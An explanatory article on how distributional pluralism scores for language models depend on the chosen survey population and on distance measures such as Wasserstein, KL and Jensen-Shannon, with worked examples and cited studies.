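# How distributional pluralism scores depend on the reference population and the distance metric

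## What is a distributional pluralism score?

A distributional pluralism score measures how closely the spread of a language model's answers matches the spread of answers in a stated group of people. Researchers usually give the model multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey that the group has already answered, then compare the two sets of results. If 60 per cent of the group chose "yes" and 40 per cent chose "no", a model that matched the group perfectly would answer "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. The score comes from pluralistic alignment, the branch of AI research on how a system should behave when the people it serves disagree.

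A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Before the model answers a survey question, it has therefore assigned a probability to each of the options "A", "B" and "C". Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one gives the model's answer distribution. The group's answer distribution is the share of respondents who picked each option.

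A distributional pluralism score measures only whether survey shares and model probabilities agree numerically, although they are different kinds of quantity. A survey share of 60 per cent means that 60 per cent of respondents chose an answer, and each of them may be entirely certain of it. A model probability of 0.6 is the chance that one system prints a particular letter.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares survey responses with the answers of a model built by the AI company Anthropic. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of respondents in the United States, 48.67 per cent in Turkey and 83.08 per cent in Russia chose that answer. The gap between the model and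 the Russian respondents was about twice the gap between the model and the American respondents.

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition in general use. A model M is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population G if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as G is. In symbols, P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer y to the question x. *Position* also describes such a model as well calibrated to G. Calibration here means matching the distribution of G's answers, whether or not those answers are true, whereas a calibrated forecaster is normally one whose 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time.

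Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism from two other kinds. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, regardless of how many people hold each one. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of ethics.

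Matching frequencies is most obviously useful when the model stands in for a population, for instance when a survey designer tests a questionnaire on a model before paying for respondents. But Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches how common each opinion is in a population will often produce a harmful opinion if many people hold it. They suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers, which would prevent an exact match.

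### The computation, step by step

Opinion surveys are a good source of questions for a pluralism score because specialists have written and tested the questions, the answers are fixed options, and thousands of people have already replied. The questions still need some editing. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier item and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer, since the model sees each question on its own. The final score is an average over the remaining questions, so if most of them concern guns, it mainly measures how closely the model matches public opinion on that topic.

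**Choosing the population and its weights.** A survey sample rarely has the same make-up as the public it represents, so survey organisations correct for this by giving some respondents more weight than others. Suppose that young people make up 30 per cent of a country but only 20 per cent of the sample, and that 80 per cent of the young and 40 per cent of everyone else answer "yes". In the raw sample, 48 per cent answer "yes". Weighting the young to their true share raises the figure to 52 per cent, which turns a minority into a majority. Santurkar and colleagues write the human distribution as a weighted sum, D(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q), where F(h, q) records the option that respondent h picked on question q and the weights w_h, which come with the surveys, add up to one. The formula in Durmus and colleagues divides the number of respondents in a country who chose an option by the number who answered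 the question, so every respondent counts equally.

**Eliciting the model's distribution.** Santurkar and colleagues show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability of each letter as the next token. They then divide each probability by the total, excluding the option to refuse. For example, a model might give "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.15 and "C" 0.05, with the other half on tokens that are not answers. Dividing by 0.50 gives a distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The total probability on the letters varies considerably between models. Santurkar and colleagues found that it averaged at least 30 per cent for the models they tested, which in their view was enough to show that the results were not just noise. Even so, the final distribution can reflect less than half of the model's next-token probability. Researchers can also sample many answers and count them,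 or ask the model to state percentages, and the three methods can give different results.

**Measuring the distance on each question.** The simplest measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

If respondents split 60/40 between two options and the model splits 90/10, the two distributions differ by 0.3 on each option. These differences sum to 0.6, and half of that gives a distance of 0.3. The sum is halved because it counts each shifted unit of probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A distance of 0.3 means that 30 per cent of the model's probability would have to move from the first option to the second to match the respondents' distribution. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means that they have no answer in common.

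If the same 90/10 model is compared with a group that splits 85/15, the distance drops from 0.3 to 0.05. The model now looks nearly perfect instead of poorly matched, even though its answers haven't changed.

Total variation distance is at least as large as the gap on any single option, because an excess on one option has to be matched by a shortfall on others. On the democracy question, the Anthropic model was therefore at least 0.40 from the American respondents, 0.47 from the Turkish and 0.82 from the Russian.

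A model also cannot fully match two groups whose answers differ. If the groups lie 0.4 apart on some question, the model's distance to the first plus its distance to the second is at least 0.4. It can match one group and be 0.4 away from the other, or fall somewhere in between and match neither. Santurkar and colleagues note that no model can score perfectly against both Democrats and Republicans on guns with a single distribution.

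Total variation ignores the order of the answer options. On a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", moving probability one step counts the same as moving it to the far end. This is why Santurkar and colleagues preferred the Wasserstein distance, which gives more weight to longer moves. Other studies use the Kullback-Leibler or Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, like total variation, compare the probabilities option by option, but with different formulas.

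The last step is to average the distance over all questions. Many researchers first subtract the distance from one to turn it into a similarity, so a high score means good agreement in some papers and poor agreement in others. The average also hides how the errors are spread across questions. A model that misses by 0.3 on every question has the same average distance as one that is exactly right on half of them and misses by 0.6 on the rest.

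The procedure works with whole distributions at every step. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this over the common practice of comparing average answers, because a public that divides evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same average as one in which everyone is neutral.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two datasets from 2023 established the method. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of about 10,000 people in the United States whom the Pew Research Center recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses. The polls date from 2017 to 2021, and each had roughly 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions on subjects such as gun ownership, privacy, driverless cars and family life. For each question, it gives the distribution of answers for the US public as a whole and for 60 demographic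 groups, defined by traits such as region, age, education, income, religion and party.

For each question, Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from one. The OpinionQA score is the average over the questions, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. They compare refusals separately because refusals have no natural place on an ordered scale. They applied the score to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. They described the dataset as a probe and not a benchmark to be "indiscriminately optimized", because an exact match with the opinions of the US population may not be desirable.

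Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The reference population is the public of one country at a time. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, again averaged over questions, although they note that their method would work with any other similarity measure. The comparison with a country can only use questions its people were asked, and these vary by country, so two national scores may be based on partly different questions.

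Scores from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA are not directly comparable, even though both run from 0 to 1 and both concern opinions, because the datasets differ in reference population, distance measure and questions. Suppose that all respondents choose "a great deal" on a four-point scale and a model puts all its probability on the neighbouring option, "a fair amount". The OpinionQA formula gives 0.67, while the GlobalOpinionQA formula, with logarithms to base 2, gives 0. A model that scored 0.8 on OpinionQA and 0.6 on GlobalOpinionQA might therefore be worse at matching foreign publics than the American one, or the whole gap might come from the formula. Comparing scores only for the United States, which both datasets cover, would not resolve this, because the questions, the weighting and the metric would still differ.

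### Whose answers count

Someone must choose the population G before the score can be computed. Sorensen and colleagues leave that choice open. They list the need for a predetermined population as a limitation of distributional pluralism, ask who the target should be for a general system like ChatGPT, and say they do not aim to settle whom models should align with.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* hypothesizes that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users, but its experiments on opinion questions used different reference populations. They compared models from 2023 and early 2024 with the national publics of Japan, the United States and Germany. The models were further from all three publics after tuning than before. This gives some support to the hypothesis, but it applies to internet users only to the extent that those publics resemble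 them.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the question of whose preferences count as a separate part of any claim about pluralism. Their survey of the literature, which runs to October 2026, has two layers. One is the objective, meaning Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. The other is the human reference, for which they distinguish three classes:

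- An aggregate population is any defined population that a study does not divide by geography or demographic traits. It need not be the population of the world.
- A country or region is a reference of its own class only where a study uses geography to condition or compare answers.
- A subgroup is a part of a population that one or more social or demographic traits pick out, such as women over 65.

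The same people can fall into different classes depending on the comparison. Wu and Bodhwani classify the US public as an aggregate population in OpinionQA, but under country and region in GlobalOpinionQA, where it is one of the national publics. They classify the 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues as work that does not specify its human reference.

Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 state both an objective and a human reference clearly enough to classify. A tally of the paper-by-paper coding gives 14 that use countries or regions, 11 that use subgroups and seven that use an aggregate population, with three papers falling into two classes. Wu and Bodhwani count combinations of objective and reference, so a paper can count more than once. They report 17 combinations for countries and regions, 14 for subgroups and seven for aggregate populations. For distributional pluralism alone, the figures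 are ten, five and three, so a claim of distributional pluralism in this collection most often means a match with national publics. The survey has no separate class for experts and generally excludes references defined by a role. These numbers describe one collection of papers, not the whole field, and no second coder checked the coding.

Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example to show why the reference class has to be stated. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first, 80 per cent say "yes"; in the second, 20 per cent do. A model that is told which group to represent reverses these figures, giving 20 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. Averaged over both groups, the people and the model both split 50/50, so the total variation distance is zero. Within each group the distance is 0.6, but a report that gave only the aggregate score would not show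 this error.

Finer groups would reveal the error, but the human shares are estimates, and they are less precise when fewer people are sampled. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. In a subgroup of 50, the standard error is about 7 points, so a model could match the real split exactly and still be 0.05 away from the measured one.

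## What do Wasserstein, KL and Jensen-Shannon each measure?

Even if a survey gave a group's shares exactly, the distance between the group and a model would still depend on the formula. An invented question shows how much. It has four ordered options, "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", and the public is polarised: 40 per cent of people choose each extreme and 10 per cent choose each moderate answer. The human distribution is H = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). Three models answer the same question:

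- Model A is centrist: (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1).
- Model B is one-sided: (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).
- Model C never answers "disagree" but is otherwise close: (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.4).

Each model is the worst match to the public under at least one standard measure. Model A is furthest by total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence, model B by Wasserstein distance, and model C by KL divergence in one of its two directions.

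### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. It is also called the earth mover's distance, after the image of shovelling one heap of soil into the shape of another.

Turning model A into H means moving 0.3 of the probability from "agree" to "strongly agree" and 0.3 from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Each move is one step, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.6. For model B, 0.3 has to move from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". That is half as much probability, but it moves three steps, so the distance is 0.9. For model C, 0.1 has to move two steps, from "strongly agree" to "disagree", so the distance is 0.2.

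On an ordered scale there is no need to search for the cheapest plan, because a formula gives its cost directly. The cumulative share F(k) is the share of answers on option k or any option before it. For a scale of N options:

W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

The gap at option k is the net probability that has to cross the boundary between that option and the next. Each crossing is one step, so the gaps add up to the total work.

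| | Cumulative share at option 1 | At option 2 | At option 3 | Gaps from H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | | |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 |

The largest possible distance on N equally spaced options is N − 1, when the two distributions sit entirely at opposite ends. Dividing by this maximum, as OpinionQA does, gives 0.2 for model A, 0.3 for B and 0.07 for C. Some studies skip this step. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds up nine gaps without dividing, so its distances can be well above 1 and are not comparable with OpinionQA's.

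Models A and B make different kinds of error. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares models with people on numerical decisions, such as how much stock to order, and splits the gap between their distributions into differences in average and in spread. If the four options are numbered 1 to 4, H and model A both have an average of 2.5, so model A's error is entirely in the spread. Model B's average is 1.6, which is too low by 0.9, the same as its Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference in averages, and the two are equal whenever all the probability has to move in the same direction.

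Wasserstein therefore penalises a model whose answers lean to one side more heavily than one whose answers make a divided public look moderate. For a researcher studying polarisation, model A may well be the worse of the two, because it gives the moderate answers a probability of 0.8 when only 20 per cent of people choose them.

### KL divergence in two directions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of probabilities where total variation uses differences:

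KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

For each answer, KL divergence takes the logarithm of its probability under P, the first distribution, divided by its probability under Q, then weights the result by the probability under P. Adding these terms gives the total. Answers that are rarer under Q than under P increase it, and answers that are more common under Q reduce it. The total is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

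Putting the human distribution first gives these results, leaving out any option on which the two distributions agree, since the logarithm of 1 is zero:

- KL(H‖A) = 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 1.109 − 0.277 ≈ 0.83
- KL(H‖B) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.224 + 0.555 ≈ 0.33
- KL(H‖C) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0), which is infinite

Model C gives no probability to an answer that a tenth of the public chose, and this one omission outweighs everything it gets right. If the model comes first instead, the results are different:

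- KL(A‖H) ≈ 0.83, as before
- KL(B‖H) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.392 − 0.139 ≈ 0.25
- KL(C‖H) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.11

Reversing the order in KL moves Model C from worst to best. The weights are now the model's own probabilities, so the missing option has a weight of zero and adds nothing directly to the divergence. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, warn that this reversal could change the conclusion about how well a model represents people, as it does for Model C.

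Published studies differ in which distribution they put first. Johnson's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, puts the human distribution first. She compared PaLM, a 2022 Google model since withdrawn, with national answers to the World Values Survey, and chose KL as her main measure because it responds strongly when a model gives almost no probability to a minority answer. On whether abortion is justifiable, PaLM gave "always justifiable" a probability of 0.5 per cent, while 12 per cent of French respondents chose it. That option alone adds 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.005), or about 0.38 nats, which is more than model B's entire divergence. With the model first, the same option would contribute about −0.02 nats.

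Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, computed KL divergence from the model's distribution to the reference distribution. They compared 43 models, the newest from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, with US census data on 25 questions about topics such as employment and health insurance. KL in this direction most heavily penalizes answers that the model gives often and people rarely give. It is infinite when a model puts any probability on an answer that nobody in the reference data chose.

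The order of the two distributions in KL divergence matters for a model that spreads its answers evenly, as many of the tested models did once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options. One census question asks whether a person has given birth in the past year, and most people answer "no". Suppose that 95 per cent do and that a model splits 50/50. The divergence is 0.83 nats with the model first and 0.49 with the humans first. As the human answers become more lopsided, the model-first figure can grow without limit, but the human-first figure for an evenly split model cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

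Human-first KL is better for studying whether a model leaves out minority views, while model-first KL is better for studying whether it produces answers that hardly anyone in the group would give.

### What to do about zeros

An infinite divergence on one question makes the average over all questions infinite, so researchers who use KL often apply smoothing, which replaces zeros with a small positive number. The size of that number can decide the ranking. If model C's zero becomes 0.01, and the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, KL(H‖C) is 0.15 and model C is the best of the three. With 0.0001, the divergence is 0.60, between models B and A. With 0.000001, it is 1.06, and model C is the worst. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.23 nats, even though none of these changes would be visible in a chart of the model's answers.

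A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so an exact zero in its answer distribution usually results from how the researchers obtained that distribution. If they sample 100 answers, an option with a true probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing. If they read token probabilities through a company's programming interface, they may see only the most likely tokens. Santurkar and colleagues could see the top 100 from OpenAI and the top ten from AI21 Labs, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see only the top five from OpenAI.

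When an answer letter was missing from the list, both teams assigned it the smaller of the total remaining probability and the lowest listed probability. This is an upper limit, so the letter's true probability may be lower and the omission more severe than it appears. If the assigned value is small, it introduces little error in these two studies, because a small probability has little effect on the Wasserstein distance or model-first KL, though it could determine the result in human-first KL.

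Human data also contain zeros by chance. If 3 per cent of a group hold a view, a random sample of 50 people has a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. If that happens, model-first KL is infinite even for a model that gives the view its correct share.

An option's wording can also give it a near-zero probability. Johnson found that models sometimes gave almost no probability to options containing the word "rather", as in "rather important", whatever the question was about. Human-first KL would count this as a failure to represent the people who chose "rather important". Johnson therefore estimated how much the model favoured each phrase in neutral contexts and corrected for it before computing the divergence. The corrected score better reflects how the model responds to the question's subject, but it no longer describes the answers the model would give.

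### Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. If M is the average of P and Q, option by option, then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The midpoint is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the formula never divides by zero. Swapping P and Q also makes no difference. In nats, the three models come out as follows:

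- For model A, the midpoint is 0.25 on every option. Both KL terms are 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193, so the divergence is 0.193.
- For model B, the midpoint is (0.55, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25). The two terms are 0.061 and 0.077, with a mean of 0.069.
- For model C, the midpoint is (0.45, 0.1, 0.05, 0.4). The two terms are 0.022 and 0.053, with a mean of 0.037.

JS divergence measures how much information, on average, an answer gives you about whether it came from the public or the model, if a coin toss decided which to draw it from. Measured in bits, it is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

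In this game, model A is the easiest to tell apart from the public, because moderate answers usually come from the model and extreme ones from people. Model B is harder to distinguish because it matches the public exactly on both moderate options. JS doesn't depend on the number of steps between options, which is why it ranks B closer to the public than A, while Wasserstein reverses that order.

JS penalizes model C's missing answer, but only by a limited amount. An option that a share p of people choose and the model never gives contributes p/2 bits. For model C that is 0.05 bits, out of a total of 0.054. Almost all of the JS divergence therefore comes from the omission, whereas total variation counts the model's two errors equally because each is a gap of 0.1. KL and JS ignore the categories' positions on the scale, but they do distinguish between reducing a common answer's share and removing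 a rare answer entirely. The objection in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that they treat all mismatches between categories equally is therefore only partly right.

Even so, leaving out the views of a tenth of the public changes the result by only 0.05 on a scale that runs to 1. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example, in which people answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the model answers (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the total variation distance is only 0.1. They recommend reporting missing answers alongside the overall distance.

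Many studies use the square root of the JS divergence, called the JS distance, and the two are easy to confuse. With natural logarithms, model A, the worst of the three, has a divergence of 0.193, and model C, the best, has a distance of 0.193. The base of the logarithm also matters. With base 2, the largest possible value of either quantity is 1. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for the divergence and 0.83 for the distance. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both the quantity and the base. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the models that score answers during training, divides each distance by its largest possible value, which makes the base irrelevant.

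Taking the square root preserves the ranking of models on a single question but can change their ranking on an average across questions. Suppose one model matches the public exactly on one question and has a divergence of 0.36 on another, while a second model has a divergence of 0.16 on both. The second model has the lower average divergence, 0.16 against 0.18. The first has the lower average distance, 0.3 against 0.4, because the square root shrinks large errors relative to small ones.

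The JS distance is a true metric, which is partly why Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) preferred it to KL in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. A true metric obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going direct. The JS divergence does not obey this rule. Suppose one group always answers "yes", another always answers "no", and a model splits 50/50. The divergence between the groups is 1 bit, but the divergence between the model and each group is only 0.31 bits, for a total of 0.62. The JS distance is also 1 between the groups, but it is 0.56 between the model and each group, for a total of 1.12. The distance is therefore the better choice for measuring how far a compromise model is from two opposed groups.

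The full results for the three models are:

| Measure | Model A, centrist | Model B, one-sided | Model C, omits an option | Furthest from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Wasserstein | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | B |
| Wasserstein divided by 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.07 | B |
| KL, human first (nats) | 0.83 | 0.33 | infinite | C |
| KL, model first (nats) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.11 | A |
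| JS divergence (nats) | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.037 | A |
| JS distance (base 2) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.23 | A |

### Do the options have an order?

Santurkar and colleagues use an example to argue for Wasserstein when answer options are ordered. Every respondent answers "a great deal" to a question, while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation (1), KL (infinite) and JS (1 bit) are the same for both models. On a four-point scale, the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.33 for the first model and 1 for the second.

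Hong and colleagues object that the options in a multiple-choice question are often separate categories with no meaningful distance between them. The World Values Survey, for example, asks which of four aims is most important for the country: a stable economy, a more humane society, a society where ideas count more than money, or the fight against crime. Numbering these 1 to 4 would put the economy three steps from crime. If the public always chose the economy and a model always chose crime, the normalised Wasserstein distance would be 1. Listing crime second would reduce the distance to 0.33, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

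Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. Wasserstein takes account of the distances between options, which are meaningful only when the options form a scale. The dispute disappears when there are only two options, because the normalised Wasserstein distance then equals total variation.

One solution is to choose the measure question by question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses normalised Wasserstein for ordinal questions and total variation for nominal ones. These fit together well because total variation is a Wasserstein distance in which any two different options are 1 apart. *Reward Model Perspectives* pairs Wasserstein with the JS distance, so how each question is classified matters more. Model C's error is 0.07 if the question is classified as ordinal (Wasserstein) and 0.23 if nominal (JS distance).

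It isn't always obvious whether an attribute is nominal or ordinal. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which compares models with surveys on party preferences, classifies both education and gender as nominal and uses the JS distance for both. But levels of schooling have an order, so another researcher could reasonably have used Wasserstein for education.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Wasserstein and JS distances with equal weight. On the invented question, with normalised Wasserstein and base-2 logarithms, the combined distance is 0.36 for model A, 0.31 for B and 0.15 for C. Model A is again the worst, because the JS distances of A and B differ by more than their Wasserstein distances do. Model B would be the worst only if Wasserstein had a weight above about 0.68. Anyone using the combination therefore still has to decide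 which error matters more when choosing the weight.

### Spacing, "neither" and refusals

Even when the answer options are ordered, the usual Wasserstein formula gives every step between neighboring options the same length. The step from "agree" to "disagree" may well be longer than the step from "strongly agree" to "agree", because it crosses from one side of an argument to the other. A researcher can allow for this by giving each option a position on a line and multiplying the gap between the two distributions' cumulative shares at each step by the length of that step.

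Some rankings stay the same whatever the spacing. Models A and B have the same gaps at the first and last boundaries, but B also has a gap in the middle, so B can never be closer to the public than A. The ranking of A and C could reverse, but only on an extreme scale where the middle step is more than five times as long as each of the others.

A statistic can also use the order without assuming any spacing. One statistic that Hong and colleagues use in their significance tests is the largest single gap between the cumulative shares. This gap is 0.3 for both A and B, so the claim that B is worse depends on adding up distances along the scale, not on order alone.

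Merging options changes the spacing more drastically, because it reduces some steps to zero. Johnson collapsed the survey's ten-point scales into a positive and a negative category because the models she tested could not spread probability reliably over ten options. She considered three or four categories but thought the cut-off points would be arbitrary. However, using only two categories can hide differences between distributions. If the invented question is reduced to "agree" and "disagree", the public and the centrist model A both split 50/50, so model A matches the public perfectly despite having had the largest total variation distance of the three models.

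**Middle answers.** Surveys often list "neither" or "about the same" after the other options, so numbering the options in order would put these answers at the end of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues move them to the middle. For example, they place "very good" at 1, "very bad" at 2 and "neither good nor bad" at 1.5. Numbered in order, "neither" would be one step from "very bad" and two steps from "very good". The later paper *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reuses their positions.

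The correction also affects the normalisation. With three options, N − 1 is 2, but the greatest distance between the positions is now only 1. Applied as written, the OpinionQA formula would never give a similarity below 0.5 on such a question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* avoids this by dividing by the greatest distance between any two responses.

Placing "neither" in the middle also keeps the Wasserstein penalty for choosing it low. If the public splits evenly between "very good" and "very bad", a model that always answers "neither" has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, the same as a model that always answers "very good". By total variation, the first model is twice as far from the public as the second (1 against 0.5), because nobody in the public chose "neither".

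"Not sure" is harder to place on a scale. One OpinionQA question asks whether a practice is always, sometimes, rarely or never acceptable, and also offers "not sure". Putting that answer in the middle would treat people without an opinion as if their view lay between "sometimes" and "rarely". If 40 per cent of people say "yes", 20 per cent say "no" and 40 per cent say "not sure", dropping the last group turns "yes" into a two-thirds majority. Total variation, KL and JS can keep "not sure" as one more category, because they don't require answers to have positions on a scale.

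Santurkar and colleagues report refusal rates separately from the main OpinionQA score. The rates were 1.5 per cent for the survey respondents, 2.0 per cent for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and 21.2 per cent for AI21's j1-grande. Because the score excludes refusals, a model that refused 21.2 per cent of the time and otherwise matched the public exactly would have a perfect score. If refusal counted as an ordinary answer, its total variation distance from the public would be about 0.20.

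## When does the choice of metric change the conclusion?

Different metrics applied to the same models usually rank the same method first if its lead is large. The order of the other methods and the size of the gaps vary more between metrics. A model can also fit well on every metric while combining opinions in ways that the public does not.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict text. AI companies usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which produces a tuned model. Sorensen and colleagues found, using the JS distance, that tuned models fit national publics less well than base models do. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from the US public was 0.36 before tuning and 0.52 after. The same pattern appears in OpinionQA, which uses the Wasserstein distance.

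The two studies also differed in their models and questions, so they aren't a controlled test of the metric. But there is reason to expect the same result from any metric, because tuning tends to concentrate probability on one answer, which is an error whenever people disagree. Suppose that 60 per cent of people say "yes", a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and its tuned version gives it 0.98. On a two-option question, total variation, Wasserstein, JS and both directions of KL all increase as the model's share moves further from the human share in the same direction, so they would all rank the base model ahead of the tuned one.

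These results describe models from 2022 to early 2024. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on a different kind of tuning, a method from Cao and colleagues (2025) that trains a model directly on the answer distributions from surveys. On questions left out of the training, the paper compares this method with direct prompting, which just tells the model which country to answer for.

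| Model | JS distance, direct prompting | JS distance, survey-trained | Wasserstein, direct prompting | Wasserstein, survey-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.256 | 0.149 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.271 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.252 | 0.361 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.238 |

Under both metrics, survey training improved three models and made Qwen2.5-7B much worse, so further training doesn't always reduce the match with the public. The size of the improvement depended on the metric. The distance for Phi-3.5 fell by 13 per cent under JS but by only 1.5 per cent under Wasserstein. None of these comparisons sets a base model against its own tuned version, so they don't show whether the earlier gap persists in newer models.

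### The most common answer or the whole distribution

One of the clearest reversals in OpinionQA depends on whether the metric counts the spread of answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model from 2022, looked close to American liberals when they compared only the most common answers, but far from liberals when they compared whole distributions.

Both results can be true because a model can match a group's most common answer while rarely giving the answers of those who disagree. If liberals split 60/40 on a question and a model splits 99/1, the most common answer is the same, but the total variation distance is 0.39. A model that split 45/55 would get the most common answer wrong, but its distance would be only 0.15. This second model reproduces the disagreement among liberals better, although the first is better at predicting what most of them think.

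Wu and colleagues report that in 56.8 per cent of the country and question pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, no more than 60 per cent of respondents chose the same answer. Comparing only the most popular answers therefore ignores at least 40 per cent of respondents in these pairs.

Some researchers still reduce the model, the public or both to a single answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 survey-based studies, five of which score models by accuracy, a count of matching answers. Others use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the model gives the same answer every time.

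Libovický compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. One metric was the mean squared difference, which is the squared gap between the model's average answer and the public's, averaged over the questions, with answers scaled from 0 to 1. When Mistral 7B was asked to explain its reasoning before answering, its difference from the US public was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. The first is more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069), and the second is about the same as the difference between Germany and Czechia (0.024).

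Whether sampling improves the fit can depend on the metric. When Llama 3 8B gave only a number as its answer, sampling moved its average answer closer to the US public's, reducing the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073. But it also moved the distribution of answers further from the public's, raising the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

### *Demographic Pluralism* under three metrics

Wu and colleagues propose a way to predict a country's answers without survey answers. Their method first chooses traits that seem relevant to the question, such as age and religion, and builds demographic groups from them. A language model writes several perspectives for each group, and another predicts an answer distribution from each perspective. The method then averages these distributions within each group and across groups.

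They compare it with direct prompting and two other baselines. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason through several viewpoints before it answers, and Modular Pluralism averages the predictions of models trained on texts from different communities. The tests cover four language models and two sets of questions, GlobalOpinionQA and VITAL. VITAL is a subset on health and the environment that includes only questions on which people disagree.

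Wu and colleagues use the JS distance as their main metric. An appendix adds normalised Wasserstein and a hybrid that uses Wasserstein for ordinal questions and JS for nominal ones. They say that "all three metrics support the same conclusions".

The paper's main conclusion holds under every metric tested. The proposed method beats all three baselines in all 24 combinations of model, question set and metric, whether it weights the groups equally or by population. The size of the improvement does depend on the metric. Compared with Modular Pluralism, the better version of the method reduces the JS distance by 8.4 to 26.4 per cent, the hybrid distance by 7.5 to 22.2 per cent, and the Wasserstein distance by only 3.7 to 14.9 per cent.

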